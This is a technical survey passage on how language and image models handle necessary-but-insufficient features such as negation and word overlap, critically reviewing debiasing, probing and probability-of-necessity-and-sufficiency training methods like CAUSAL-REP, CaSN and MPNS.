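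## Necessary but insufficient features in language tasks

A model needs the word "not" to read many sentences correctly, whereas it can safely ignore the date stamp on a photograph. Joshi and colleagues looked for this difference in trained models in 2022, and their work is still the closest experimental comparison of the two kinds of feature. The models they used are now old. Most of the experiments use RoBERTa-large, a text model from 2019, and one uses LSTMs, an even older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

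The main data come from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis and is labeled "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral". Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant feature by ending the hypothesis with "!!" in 25% of the pairs, 90% of which were neutral. They compared it with two natural features that they consider necessary but insufficient: negation words, which often accompany contradiction, and word overlap between the two sentences, which often accompanies entailment.

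### Two tests of word overlap

To find out whether a model relies on "!!", we can delete it and see whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. This test doesn't work for "not", because a good model should often change its prediction when that word is deleted. We need to know whether the model treats "not" as sufficient for a contradiction, so we have to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence until the true label changes. Those changes introduce other features that the model may not handle correctly.

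Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters with two test sets for word overlap. HANS, which Tom McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, contains artificial pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail that the senators helped the managers. The other set contains ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

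| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large hardly seems to rely on overlap on the MNLI pairs, but it misclassifies almost half of the non-entailment pairs in HANS. Joshi and colleagues explain that HANS also requires understanding the passive voice and words like "probably", which MNLI rarely tests.

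Unfamiliar grammar can't fully explain the errors. It would cause mistakes on pairs both with and without entailment, but RoBERTa-large made almost none on the HANS pairs with entailment. The model apparently defaulted to "entailment" when uncertain, as we would expect if it relied on overlap. HANS therefore detects the shortcut but exaggerates how often the shortcut causes errors in ordinary text.

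### Training on balanced data

A common remedy is to balance the training data, such as by discarding examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model then performs equally well with and without the feature. They divided the pairs into two groups, balanced the labels within each, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. For punctuation, the groups were pairs with and without "!!". For overlap, they were pairs that shared more than 80% of the hypothesis's words and pairs that shared less than 20%.

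Accuracy was similar across the punctuation groups but very different across the overlap groups. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially those with entailment. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high- and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" for a high-overlap pair, but it may need to know that somebody who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place for a low-overlap one.

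The comparison between punctuation and overlap is uneven. The researchers added "!!" to existing pairs, so the groups with and without it contain the same kinds of sentences. Overlap occurs naturally and also separates the pairs by difficulty. A natural feature with no effect on the label, such as the topic, might do the same. The experiment shows that balancing the labels doesn't make two groups equally hard, but it doesn't show that necessity causes the difference.

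Balancing can still help with necessary features because it gives rare combinations more weight in training. For instance, a favourable review that contains "not" often involves a double negation or a comparison, and the model needs enough examples to learn such constructions.

### Removing a feature from the representation

Another remedy is to erase the feature from the representation. Joshi and colleagues used *iterative null-space projection*, which repeats three steps:

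1. Train a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the feature from the representation.
2. Remove the direction that the probe used from every representation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.

They applied this to RoBERTa-large after training it on balanced data. For word overlap, the probe's accuracy fell sharply only after about 300 rounds. The model's accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment also fell sharply, while its average accuracy over all pairs fell less. For negation, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy.

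The representation has 1,024 dimensions, and each round removes one, so 300 rounds erase almost a third of it. Removing 300 random directions would show how much of the loss is due to the amount erased, but Joshi and colleagues don't report this control.

Their explanation is that a needed feature affects the label jointly with other features, so removing it also removes the combination. For example, suppose a label applies exactly when A and B are both present, and that A and B are independent and each present half the time. A model with access to both is always right. Without A, its accuracy falls to 75%, and B alone does not improve on always predicting that the label is absent. Removing a marker that merely copies the label would not lower accuracy, since the model could still use A and B.

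### Why a probe still finds the feature

This explanation also addresses the puzzling finding in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) that pushing a model harder away from a biased feature made that feature easier to extract from the model's representation. If a network stores "not good" as a unit, a probe can detect from it that the sentence contains "not", even when "not" alone gives no information about the label.

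Joshi and colleagues built two tasks from sequences of ten symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two symbols match, whether or not the symbol 2 appears. In the other, a 2 in the sequence reverses that label. They varied the correlation between the 2 and the label, trained an LSTM on each version, and measured how easily a probe could detect the 2.

When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as its correlation with the label weakened, but when the label depended on it, it remained easy to detect even with no correlation. The 2 and the label were then independent, so the 2 could not be inferred from the label alone, and the network must have kept separate information about it. But the 2 is also sufficient to produce the label, so the experiment only compares a feature that the network needs with one that it doesn't.

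On MNLI, Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary training with four methods that weaken the link between feature and label. The table shows *compression*, which measures how much the representation shortens a coded list of which examples have the feature. Higher values mean the feature is easier to extract.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
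| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

No method made the necessary features harder to extract. The irrelevant feature, "!!", became much harder to extract with subsampling and group DRO, slightly harder with the product of experts, and no harder with debiased focal loss. After subsampling, the probe still detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for overlap. A probe therefore shows what a representation contains, but not whether the model uses it.

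*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that a later method called DCT made overlap and negation harder to extract than ordinary training did on SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs. The other debiasing methods in the comparison made several such features easier to extract. Better debiasing therefore doesn't have to make needed features more prominent, although a model that handles negation correctly must retain some information about it.

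### Two rival principles

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in a test of language understanding, each label should be equally likely given any single word, so that no word alone gives information about the label. "Amazing" usually signals a favourable review, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader reads the rest.

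They also show why real datasets break this rule. Suppose that "amazing" would occur equally often in positive and negative examples, but the people who write the dataset discard a share r of the negative examples that contain it. Then 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with the word are positive. With r = 0.1 this is 52.6%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in 100 occurrences but easy to detect in 100,000. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable correlations, and collecting more data in the same way won't remove them.

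Models learn these correlations. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words with no other text. The average probability it assigned to "contradiction" was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it.

Veitch and colleagues propose a different principle, *counterfactual invariance*, which requires a prediction to stay the same when we change something that ought not to matter. This is plainly right for a director's name. But applied literally to "not", it would require the same prediction for "The differential will grow" and "The differential will not grow". Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model discards any part of the text that affects the label and is influenced by the chosen feature, even if that part is useful in every environment.

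Yet they improved a model by training it as if negation should not matter. They grouped MNLI pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. During training, they penalized differences between the model's outputs on pairs with and without negation, comparing only pairs with the same label. Accuracy in the worst group rose sharply, with only a small loss overall. Penalizing differences across all pairs, regardless of label, didn't help.

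A model trained with the successful penalty can still use the word "not". That penalty would be zero for a perfect classifier, because the classifier's outputs would be the same for all pairs with the same label. The other penalty would be above zero, since contradictions really are more common among pairs with negation.

The two groups of researchers also imagine different changes. Joshi and colleagues remove "not" from a finished sentence, which can change its label. Veitch and colleagues treat the label as the cause of the text, because MNLI's writers had to produce a sentence for a given label. They imagine the writer making a different choice about whether to use negation, while the label stays the same. For example, a writer asked for a contradiction could have avoided "not" by writing "The differential will shrink".

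*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses invented restaurant reviews to show that neither principle implies the other. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza isn't great". The verb and adjective determine the sentiment. If 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment.

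Suppose half the positive sentences say "is great" and half "isn't disappointing", while half the negative ones say "is disappointing" and half "isn't great". Neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either reverses it.

| Part of the sentence | Predicts the label alone | Changing it changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, when reviewers prefer pizza | Yes | No |
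| Adjective, when negation is rare | Yes | Yes |
| Negation, when half of the sentences of each sentiment contain it | No | Yes |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that neither principle suits necessary features. They also state that a feature with no effect in any context leaves every label equally likely. This holds only if the feature and the label have no common cause and the labels are balanced, and "pizza" is a counterexample to the general statement.

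Gardner and colleagues' principle is easier to defend as a rule for building tests than as a rule for models. In Eisenstein's balanced reviews, no single word predicts the label, but a model still has to use the negation. This balance is unnatural, though, because half of the sentences must contain a negation. Eisenstein also points out that neither principle explains why a link between negation and sentiment seems more suspect than one between an adjective and sentiment. That judgement depends on knowledge of the language and the task.

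### How far balancing can go

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that balancing every word perfectly across labels still leaves shortcuts. In its example, the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it may then call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

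Balancing pairs of words would block this shortcut, but the same argument applies to longer phrases. Once we balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, no information about the label remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any level of balancing in between is useful. They also argue that models need some default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift, because writers leave so much unsaid.

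People can also balance data by editing examples. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong independence assumptions, the edits should reverse the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions reversed the label close to half the time, and almost all the detectable links between words and answers disappeared from the edited questions. Edits to film reviews always reversed the label, and the edited reviews were as unbalanced as the originals.

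Partial balancing remains common. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures, filters its examples to weaken the overlap cue. A rule that guesses the label from overlap alone scored 57% before filtering and 40% on the hardest filtered set.

### Scoring individual words

*Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating PN and PS for every word and deleting the lowest-scoring words, instead of balancing the data, because a word's average effect can be misleading. Removing "excellent" from "This movie is excellent and marvelous" leaves the review positive. In the paper's book reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the text had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words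 than negative ones.

Their method finds the words most strongly associated with each label. For each word, it fits one model to the texts that contain it and another to the texts that don't, then uses both to estimate how likely the label would be in the same context with and without the word. It then calculates PN and PS with the formulas that assume exogeneity and monotonicity, removes the lowest-scoring words and retrains the classifier.

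The results were mixed. On film reviews, people had judged 39% of the removed words to be spurious, compared with 35% when Cheng and colleagues ranked words by average effect. On Wikipedia comments, the figures were 29% and 42%. When they gave the scores to a second classifier trained on people's judgements, PN and PS did better than average effects on all four datasets. But on the book reviews, people had judged 119 of the 270 candidate words to be spurious, so about 44% of words removed at random would be spurious, and no method clearly did better than that.

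Cheng and colleagues find that a word's average effect falls when another word makes it redundant, and its probability of necessity (PN) falls for the same reason. For example, "excellent" is unnecessary when "marvelous" is present, although its probability of sufficiency (PS) is less affected. Deleting words with a low PN may therefore discard sufficient causes, and deleting words with a low PS may discard necessary ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" can violate monotonicity, so the estimates are least reliable for the words that most need to be combined with others.

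### Over-reliance and neglect in current models

Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would handle necessary features better, because these models have seen many more constructions and can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. There is some support for this with word overlap. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly on HANS and MNLI without examples, but much better with even one. They examined 40 of the largest model's MNLI errors and found some ambiguity in each.

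Small models still struggle with word overlap. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), barely better than always giving the same answer. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with ordinary training was right on only 9.5% of the HANS pairs that have high overlap but no entailment. Automatically searching for shortcuts and training against them raised its accuracy to 54.3%, though the result varied widely between runs.

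Benchmarks can also hide the problem. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, reports that a rule using only overlap and negation patterns scored 71.8%. With access to the symbols behind the questions, the rule scored 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten language models tested.

The evidence on negation points to two opposite failures. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use "not" only where it is relevant. If John did not visit one place, the claim that he visited it is false, but we can't tell whether he visited another. Three of seven open models scored above 85% on all the tests. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events, often answering "true" or "false" when there was no way to tell. Either the negation or the shared words could have misled them.

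The better models combined the two pieces of information. Doan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B three statements and a claim that matched only one of them. Adding or removing "not" in the matching statement changed the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant statement. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, observed such a combination inside Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early in the computation, the models move information about "not" to the word it negates. They then form a joint representation, so "not gas", for example, promotes "solid" and "liquid". This is direct evidence for the kind of combined feature that Joshi and colleagues inferred from their probes.

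A model can combine features correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues asked six open models to choose between two endings for sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models chose correctly for 45–58% of the negated sentences and 92–97% of the same sentences without the negation. Adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not by enough to produce the correct choice. Later parts of the network promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". Disabling those parts raised accuracy on the negated sentences by 8 to 21 percentage points.

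Commercial models also neglect negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the original answer. Some readers might take such an odd question for a typing error, but that wouldn't explain this pattern.

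Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions reduced the repetition but taught Gemma 3 12B a new shortcut, which was to give a few favourite answers to almost every negated question of a given type. When the original answer was itself the favourite, the model changed its answer in 19% of cases, down from 34%. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to shift further from its original answer the more confident it had been, without telling it which alternative to choose. On the type of question used in training, this raised the overall share of changed answers from 58% to 97%, and the model still gave a wide variety of answers.

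## Training representations towards necessary and sufficient causes

If necessary and sufficient causes make the best features, we can build PNS into the training objective to encourage a network to learn them. The network can also learn features that people haven't named. For example, if the label follows the rule "A or B", neither A nor B is both necessary and sufficient, but a number that is 1 when either is present and 0 otherwise has a PNS of 1. The ideal representation is therefore the correct rule for the label. Wang and Jordan make this point for yes-or-no labels: if we knew P(Y=1 | X) for every possible input, that single number would be the best necessary and sufficient representation.

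Ordinary training already fits a model to estimate P(Y | X). The model can learn the wrong rule because the data contain only some of the possible inputs, and several rules fit those inputs equally well. An objective based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) can therefore improve on ordinary training only if it adds information or an assumption that favours the right rule.

### CAUSAL-REP: holding the common cause fixed

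CAUSAL-REP, the method of Wang and Jordan, needs only one dataset and no environment labels. Its extra assumption is their causal graph, in which an unobserved design C makes the pixels vary together and only the pixels affect the label. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a *factor model* to the inputs, ignoring the labels. Such a model explains many correlated pixels by a few hidden factors, and its estimate of those factors for each input serves as C.
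2. Choose a starting representation f(X) of several numbers, and fit a model that predicts the label from f(X) and C together.
3. Adjust f to raise the objective below, refit the model of the label, and repeat.
4. Discard C and train the final classifier on f(X) alone, since nothing in the method makes the relation between C and the label stable.

The objective to maximise is:

Σ log PNSⱼ + λ × [average of log(1 − Rⱼ²) − α × ‖W‖²]

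PNSⱼ is a lower bound on the conditional PNS of the jth number in the representation. For an example with label y, the method takes the probability of y with that number at its observed value, subtracts the probability of y with the number at some other value, and averages over C, keeping the other numbers fixed. It multiplies these differences over all examples, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results for all the numbers.

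The part in brackets favours representations for which the data can determine the bound. Rⱼ² is the share of the variation in the jth number that C explains. As Rⱼ² approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, because at 1 the number cannot vary while C stays fixed. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights that compute f, and penalising it favours representations that use few pixels. The settings λ and α control the strength of the penalties.

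The first part is easier to understand when the model of the label is linear, with a weight βⱼ on the jth number and a weighted sum γC of the factors. If each number has mean 0 and variance 1, then, apart from a constant:

log PNSⱼ ≈ n/(2σ²) × [βⱼ² + 2βⱼ × Cov(fⱼ, γC)]

Here n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise in the label. The term βⱼ² is large if the number still helps to predict the label when we already know C and the other numbers. The covariance term works against the purpose of the method, because it rewards a number whose contribution to the prediction rises and falls with C's. Only the Rⱼ² penalty counteracts this, so the choice of λ matters.

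A simulation shows why the other numbers must stay fixed. Z₁ is present in 40% of examples, the label copies Z₁ with 20% errors, and Z₂ is another copy of Z₁ whose error rate varies. When Z₂ has 10% errors, the simple difference in label frequencies implies a PNS of at least 0.47 for Z₂, compared with 0.6 for Z₁, although changing Z₂ never changes the label. With Z₁ held fixed, the difference for Z₂ is 0. Wang and Jordan also find that the unconditional values for Z₂ rise as it becomes a better copy, while its conditional PNS shows that it is spurious.

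### Results and limits of CAUSAL-REP

Wang and Jordan first tested CAUSAL-REP on five features, of which only two determine a real-valued label. The correlation between the features is 0.95 in training and 0.5 in the test, before noise is added. CAUSAL-REP predicted the test labels better than linear regression, and nearly as well as a regression that used only the two real causes. However, in the printed formula, the label is a weighted sum of the two observed causes plus independent noise. With enough data, ordinary regression would then also give the other three features a weight of zero, so CAUSAL-REP's advantage probably comes from working better with limited data.

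The main image test uses handwritten 3s and 8s in red or green. The factor model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that here compresses each image into 64 hidden factors. CAUSAL-REP beat an ordinary network on new data whenever the correlation between colour and digit in training was above 0.5. It stayed close to the best possible accuracy at every level of correlation, while the ordinary network became much worse as the correlation grew. Wang and Jordan report that the method was also better than standard methods at finding non-spurious representations of text.

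Colour may be an unusually easy case because it changes every pixel of the digit at once, and a factor model should capture such shared variation as C. A toy example in the later version of the paper shows the drawback of this. Every pixel equals the first pixel plus a little noise of its own, so the factor model takes the first pixel as C and leaves only the noise for the representation. If the label depended on the shared value, CAUSAL-REP would discard the information needed to predict it.

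Wang and Jordan argue that this is less of a problem in photographs. Pixels near the edges tend to vary together because they show the background, so C should mostly capture the background, while the central pixels that show the object keep most of their variation. This is plausible for a small object on a smooth background, but less so for a close-up or a label that depends on texture. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that the learned representation can be sensitive to the choice of factor model and the strength of the penalties, especially when a useful feature is strongly correlated with C.

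They also concede that a high PNS doesn't guarantee better predictions when the inputs change, because PNS depends on the population of photographs. The guarantee would hold only if the mix of photographs that share a feature stayed the same.

A variant of the method, which needs no labels, makes several altered copies of each image and learns a representation that identifies the original. *Contrastive learning*, the usual method for this task, can rely on colour unless the alterations change colour. On coloured digits that also moved around the frame, CAUSAL-REP led to better predictions on new data than contrastive learning.

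### CaSN: a representation and its contrast

PNS depends on what replaces the feature. In an example by Yang and colleagues, every animal with large eyes is a cat, every animal with small eyes is a fox, and half of those with medium eyes are cats. Changing large eyes to small ones always changes the label, so the PNS is 1. Changing them to medium ones changes the label only half the time, so the PNS is 0.5. (The example also gives a PS of 3 and a PN of 1.5, which are impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1, but both PNS values are right.) Their method, CaSN, therefore considers the least favourable replacement that is at least a distance δ from the original.

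CaSN trains two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a representation. One produces the representation c that the model will use, and the other produces a contrasting representation c̄. A single linear classifier predicts the label from either. Three error rates describe the pair:

- The *sufficiency term* SF is the share of examples in which the prediction from c is wrong.
- The *necessity term* NC is the share in which the prediction from c̄ is still right.
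- The *monotonicity term* M is the share in which the two predictions agree.

The *PNS risk* is SF + NC. It is 0 if c always gives the right label and c̄ never does. Whenever c̄ gives the right label, either c gives it too, so that the predictions agree, or c is wrong. NC is therefore at most M + SF, and the PNS risk is at most M + 2·SF. CaSN reduces M and SF instead of the PNS risk itself:

minimise over c and the classifier, maximise over c̄: M + SF + λ·KL, with c and c̄ more than δ apart

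The KL term measures how far the distributions of c and c̄ are from fixed reference distributions, and it limits how much information c can carry about the input. The maximisation adjusts the second encoder so that c̄ leaves the prediction unchanged as often as possible. The minimisation then adjusts the first encoder and the classifier so that even this c̄ changes the prediction.

As written, the minimisation can't succeed. A linear classifier splits the representation space in two with a flat boundary, so from any c we can move any distance directly away from the boundary without changing the prediction. There is therefore always a c̄ that keeps the prediction the same, which means M can always reach 1, and the term then gives the first encoder no training signal. KL doesn't prevent this, because the printed objective also maximises it over c̄. Any benefit from M must come from imperfect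 training of the second encoder, whose default learning rate is a tenth of the first one's.

M also doesn't measure monotonicity, which fails when adding a feature removes the label. Suppose c gives the wrong label in half of the examples, and c̄ gives the right one in exactly those examples. The two predictions never agree, so M is 0, even though replacing c̄ with c turns a right prediction into a wrong one in half of the examples.

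### What the PNS risk rewards

The PNS risk compares the true label with the model's own predictions from c and c̄. It does not use the label an annotator would give to a changed input. If the label is yes-or-no and c̄ always gives the opposite prediction to c, then c̄ is right exactly when c is wrong, so NC equals SF. The PNS risk is then twice the ordinary error rate, and it ranks features exactly as ordinary training does.

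Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the risk in a new environment:

new risk ≤ β × (M + 2·SF) + η

M and SF are the training values. β is the largest factor by which any kind of example becomes more common in the new environment, and η covers examples of kinds that never occur in training. β and η aren't known in advance, so training can't reduce them.

The table applies these formulas to the features A, B and Z. A and B are independent, and each is present half the time. Z matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of new ones. Mismatches become nine times as common, so β is 9. The model predicts from one feature, and c̄ always gives the opposite prediction.

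| Feature and rule | True PNS | PNS risk in training | Bound on new risk | Actual new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when Y = A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, when Y = A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| A, when Y = A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Z, a 90% copy of Y | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Z has a lower training risk than either partial cause, and the upper bound on its new risk is also lower, yet Z is the only feature that fails. The bound is correct, but it allows a risk as high as 1.8, where the maximum is 2. Because the bound holds for any representation, whether or not its features are causes, a low value in training is not evidence that a representation is causal.

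A second theorem bounds the difference between the error rate on n training examples and the true error rate. The bound is the average KL of c, plus a term that shrinks as n grows, plus a constant. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem is informative only if the average KL is below 1, which means the representation carries less than about 1.4 bits of information about each input.

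### Where exogeneity comes from

The PNS risk does not distinguish Z from a cause, so CaSN depends on some other guarantee that c is exogenous. Yang and colleagues offer three conditions, each for a different assumed causal graph.

The basic version of CaSN assumes that once we know c, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. This condition can require c to include a spurious feature. Under "A or B" with B missing from the input, Z helps predict the label even when we know A, so c must include Z to satisfy the condition. The proof that training achieves the condition uses only SF and the KL penalty, so the same guarantee would cover ordinary training with a limit on information and no contrasting representation.

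A second version, CaSN(mmd), penalises differences in the distribution of c between environments, and a third, CaSN(irm), adds the penalty from invariant risk minimization. Both need environment labels and have the problems of using stability as a test for causes.

CaSN also assumes that the representations of examples with different labels are always more than δ apart. This is false in Yang and colleagues' synthetic data, where a random flip gives different labels to examples that are otherwise alike.

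They list two limitations as "corner cases" for future work: labels that cause the input, and common causes of the features and the label. But these are two of the main ways features become spurious. They also note that their theory covers only linear classifiers.

### CaSN's results

On the synthetic data, with δ = 1.1 and the weaker spurious link (s = 0.1), CaSN's representation had a distance correlation of 0.90 with sn, 0.65 with sf, 0.67 with nc and 0.13 with sp. This generator swaps the names of sf and nc, but their correlations are almost equal, so the swap hardly affects these results. With the stronger link (s = 0.7), the correlation with sn was 0.91 and the correlation with sp rose to 0.37.

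Because the program makes sp partly from sn, the rise doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' claim that CaSN absorbs more spurious information when the link is stronger. At s = 0.7, even a perfect copy of sn would have an ordinary correlation of 0.76 with each value of sp. The scores for sf and nc are lower than we would expect, since a noisy copy of sn that scored 0.90 for sn would score about 0.81 for both. The paper doesn't explain the difference. When Yang and colleagues removed M and the distance δ, the network no longer favoured sn consistently over five runs, so these parts do have some effect in practice.

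The comparison with ordinary training on real images includes PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. In both, the model trains on three sources and is tested on the fourth. In SpuCoAnimals, each class of animal is linked to a background in the training images.

| Test | Ordinary training | CaSN |
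|---|---|---|
| PACS, average | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| VLCS, average | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 10.0 ± 0.1% | 10.3 ± 0.3% |
| SpuCoAnimals, average | 80.3 ± 4.1% | 84.3 ± 0.6% |
| SpuCoAnimals, worst group | 8.3 ± 1.3% | 9.7 ± 2.7% |
| SpuCoAnimals with balanced groups, average | 49.9 ± 1.4% | 50.5 ± 7.6% |
| SpuCoAnimals with balanced groups, worst group | 41.1 ± 2.7% | 42.0 ± 0.8% |

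Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On PACS, the averages differ by about 0.5 ± 0.4 points, with the uncertainty calculated from the standard errors of the four separate scores. Those standard errors are also uncertain because they come from two repetitions. Yang and colleagues also took the other methods' scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead of rerunning the methods.

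CaSN fails on the coloured digits, which are the clearest test of whether it avoids a spurious feature. Its accuracy of 10.3% is close to the 10% that colour alone gives and far below the 75% that shape gives, so it relied almost entirely on colour, as did every other method in the comparison.

The results for the worst group in SpuCoAnimals support the same conclusion. CaSN's accuracy on this group is 9.7%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. Balancing the groups raised this accuracy to 41.1% without CaSN and 42.0% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from knowing each example's background, and balancing lowered average accuracy by about 30 points.

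Yang and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the worst source in each dataset, where they report that CaSN beats every other method. For PACS, their table gives 81.4% as the lowest score of CaSN(mmd), but the same row lists 80.2% on sketches. The correct lead is therefore 0.9 points over ordinary training, whose lowest score is 79.3 ± 1.0%. Choosing the best of three versions of CaSN after seeing the results also favours their method.

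### MPNS: several types of data

Doctors often have several kinds of scan of the same patient, and sometimes one is missing. Chen and colleagues argue that if a model learns necessary and sufficient features from each type of data, any that remain should be enough for a good prediction. Their method, MPNS, extends an existing model that already splits its representation of each type of data into a shared part and a part specific to that type. It adds a second network, the *complement extractor*, which learns to produce representations that lead to a wrong label. For each part, the additional training loss is:

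L + L̄ + L × L̄

L is the error in predicting the true label from the main representation, and L̄ is the error in predicting a randomly chosen wrong label from the complement. Their product is meant to enforce monotonicity, and it does target the right failure, where the main representation gives the wrong label and the complement gives the right one.

However, the complement extractor sees the whole input and has its own weights. It can learn to recognise the correct class and then produce a representation of a different one, whatever features the main representation contains. L̄ can therefore become small whether or not those features are necessary. L̄ also doesn't depend on the main extractor, so multiplying L by L̄ only changes the weight of the ordinary prediction error in that extractor's training. The complement can otherwise affect the main extractor only through the classifier they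 share.

Chen and colleagues recognise that exogeneity fails for the specific parts, because the type of data influences them. They add a network that predicts the type of data from the specific part, and train the extractors to make this prediction impossible. This removes information about the type of scan but not other spurious information, so a hospital's token that appeared on every type of scan could remain.

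Their synthetic tests use the same features as Yang and colleagues' tests, divided between two types of data. The table shows the model's distance correlations with and without MPNS.

| Spurious link and type of data | sn, original | sn, MPNS | sp, original | sp, MPNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, first type | 0.626 | 0.682 | 0.291 | 0.298 |
| s = 0, second type | 0.519 | 0.649 | 0.312 | 0.364 |
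| s = 0.7, first type | 0.619 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.361 |
| s = 0.7, second type | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.371 | 0.448 |

MPNS raised the score for sn in every case, but it also raised the score for sp. At s = 0.7, part of the increase for sp may come from sn, which sp contains. At s = 0, sp is pure noise, so the representation of the second type of data must have kept more irrelevant information than before.

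The test on real data was to outline tumours in brain scans of 369 patients, divided between training, validation and testing. The *Dice score* measures how well a predicted outline overlaps with the correct one, up to 100 for a perfect match. Chen and colleagues tested every combination of four types of scan on three tumour regions, which made 45 comparisons for each model. MPNS raised the average score of one existing model, DC-Seg, from 76.15 to 76.55, and of another, ShaSpec, from 74.21 to 74.30. It improved DC-Seg in 33 comparisons but ShaSpec in only 22. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs, so we can't tell whether gains of 0.4 and 0.1 points would recur.

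Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MPNS depends on how well the original model separates shared from specific information, and that their treatment of exogeneity is approximate. They add that a necessary and sufficient feature may exist only in a combination of data types. If a diagnosis requires A on one scan and B on another, neither scan alone contains such a feature, and the argument about missing scans also fails. Chen, Cai and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied PNS to graphs.

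### Learning new classes in sequence

The strongest results for a PNS objective come from *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). In *class-incremental learning*, a model learns some classes first and others later, and must eventually recognise them all. One approach freezes the existing feature extractor and adds a new one for each batch of classes. If the first extractor learned only a few cues, such as the colour of a bird's head, once frozen it can't learn others when a similar species is added.

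Their method, CPNS, adds a penalty to the training of each new extractor:

1. Compute the new extractor's features for an example.
2. Find the competing class whose stored examples have the most similar features.
3. Make a small change to the features in the direction of that class.
4. Penalise the model if the original features give the wrong label, or if the changed ones still give the right label.

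CPNS does this both among the new classes and between old and new ones, holding the old features fixed. Zhang and colleagues explicitly define PNS in terms of the model's prediction, so the features don't have to be exogenous causes of the true label. They also measure violations of monotonicity correctly, as the share of examples in which the changed features give the right label and the original ones don't. In one experiment, this share averaged 2.3% among new classes and 4.5% between old and new ones.

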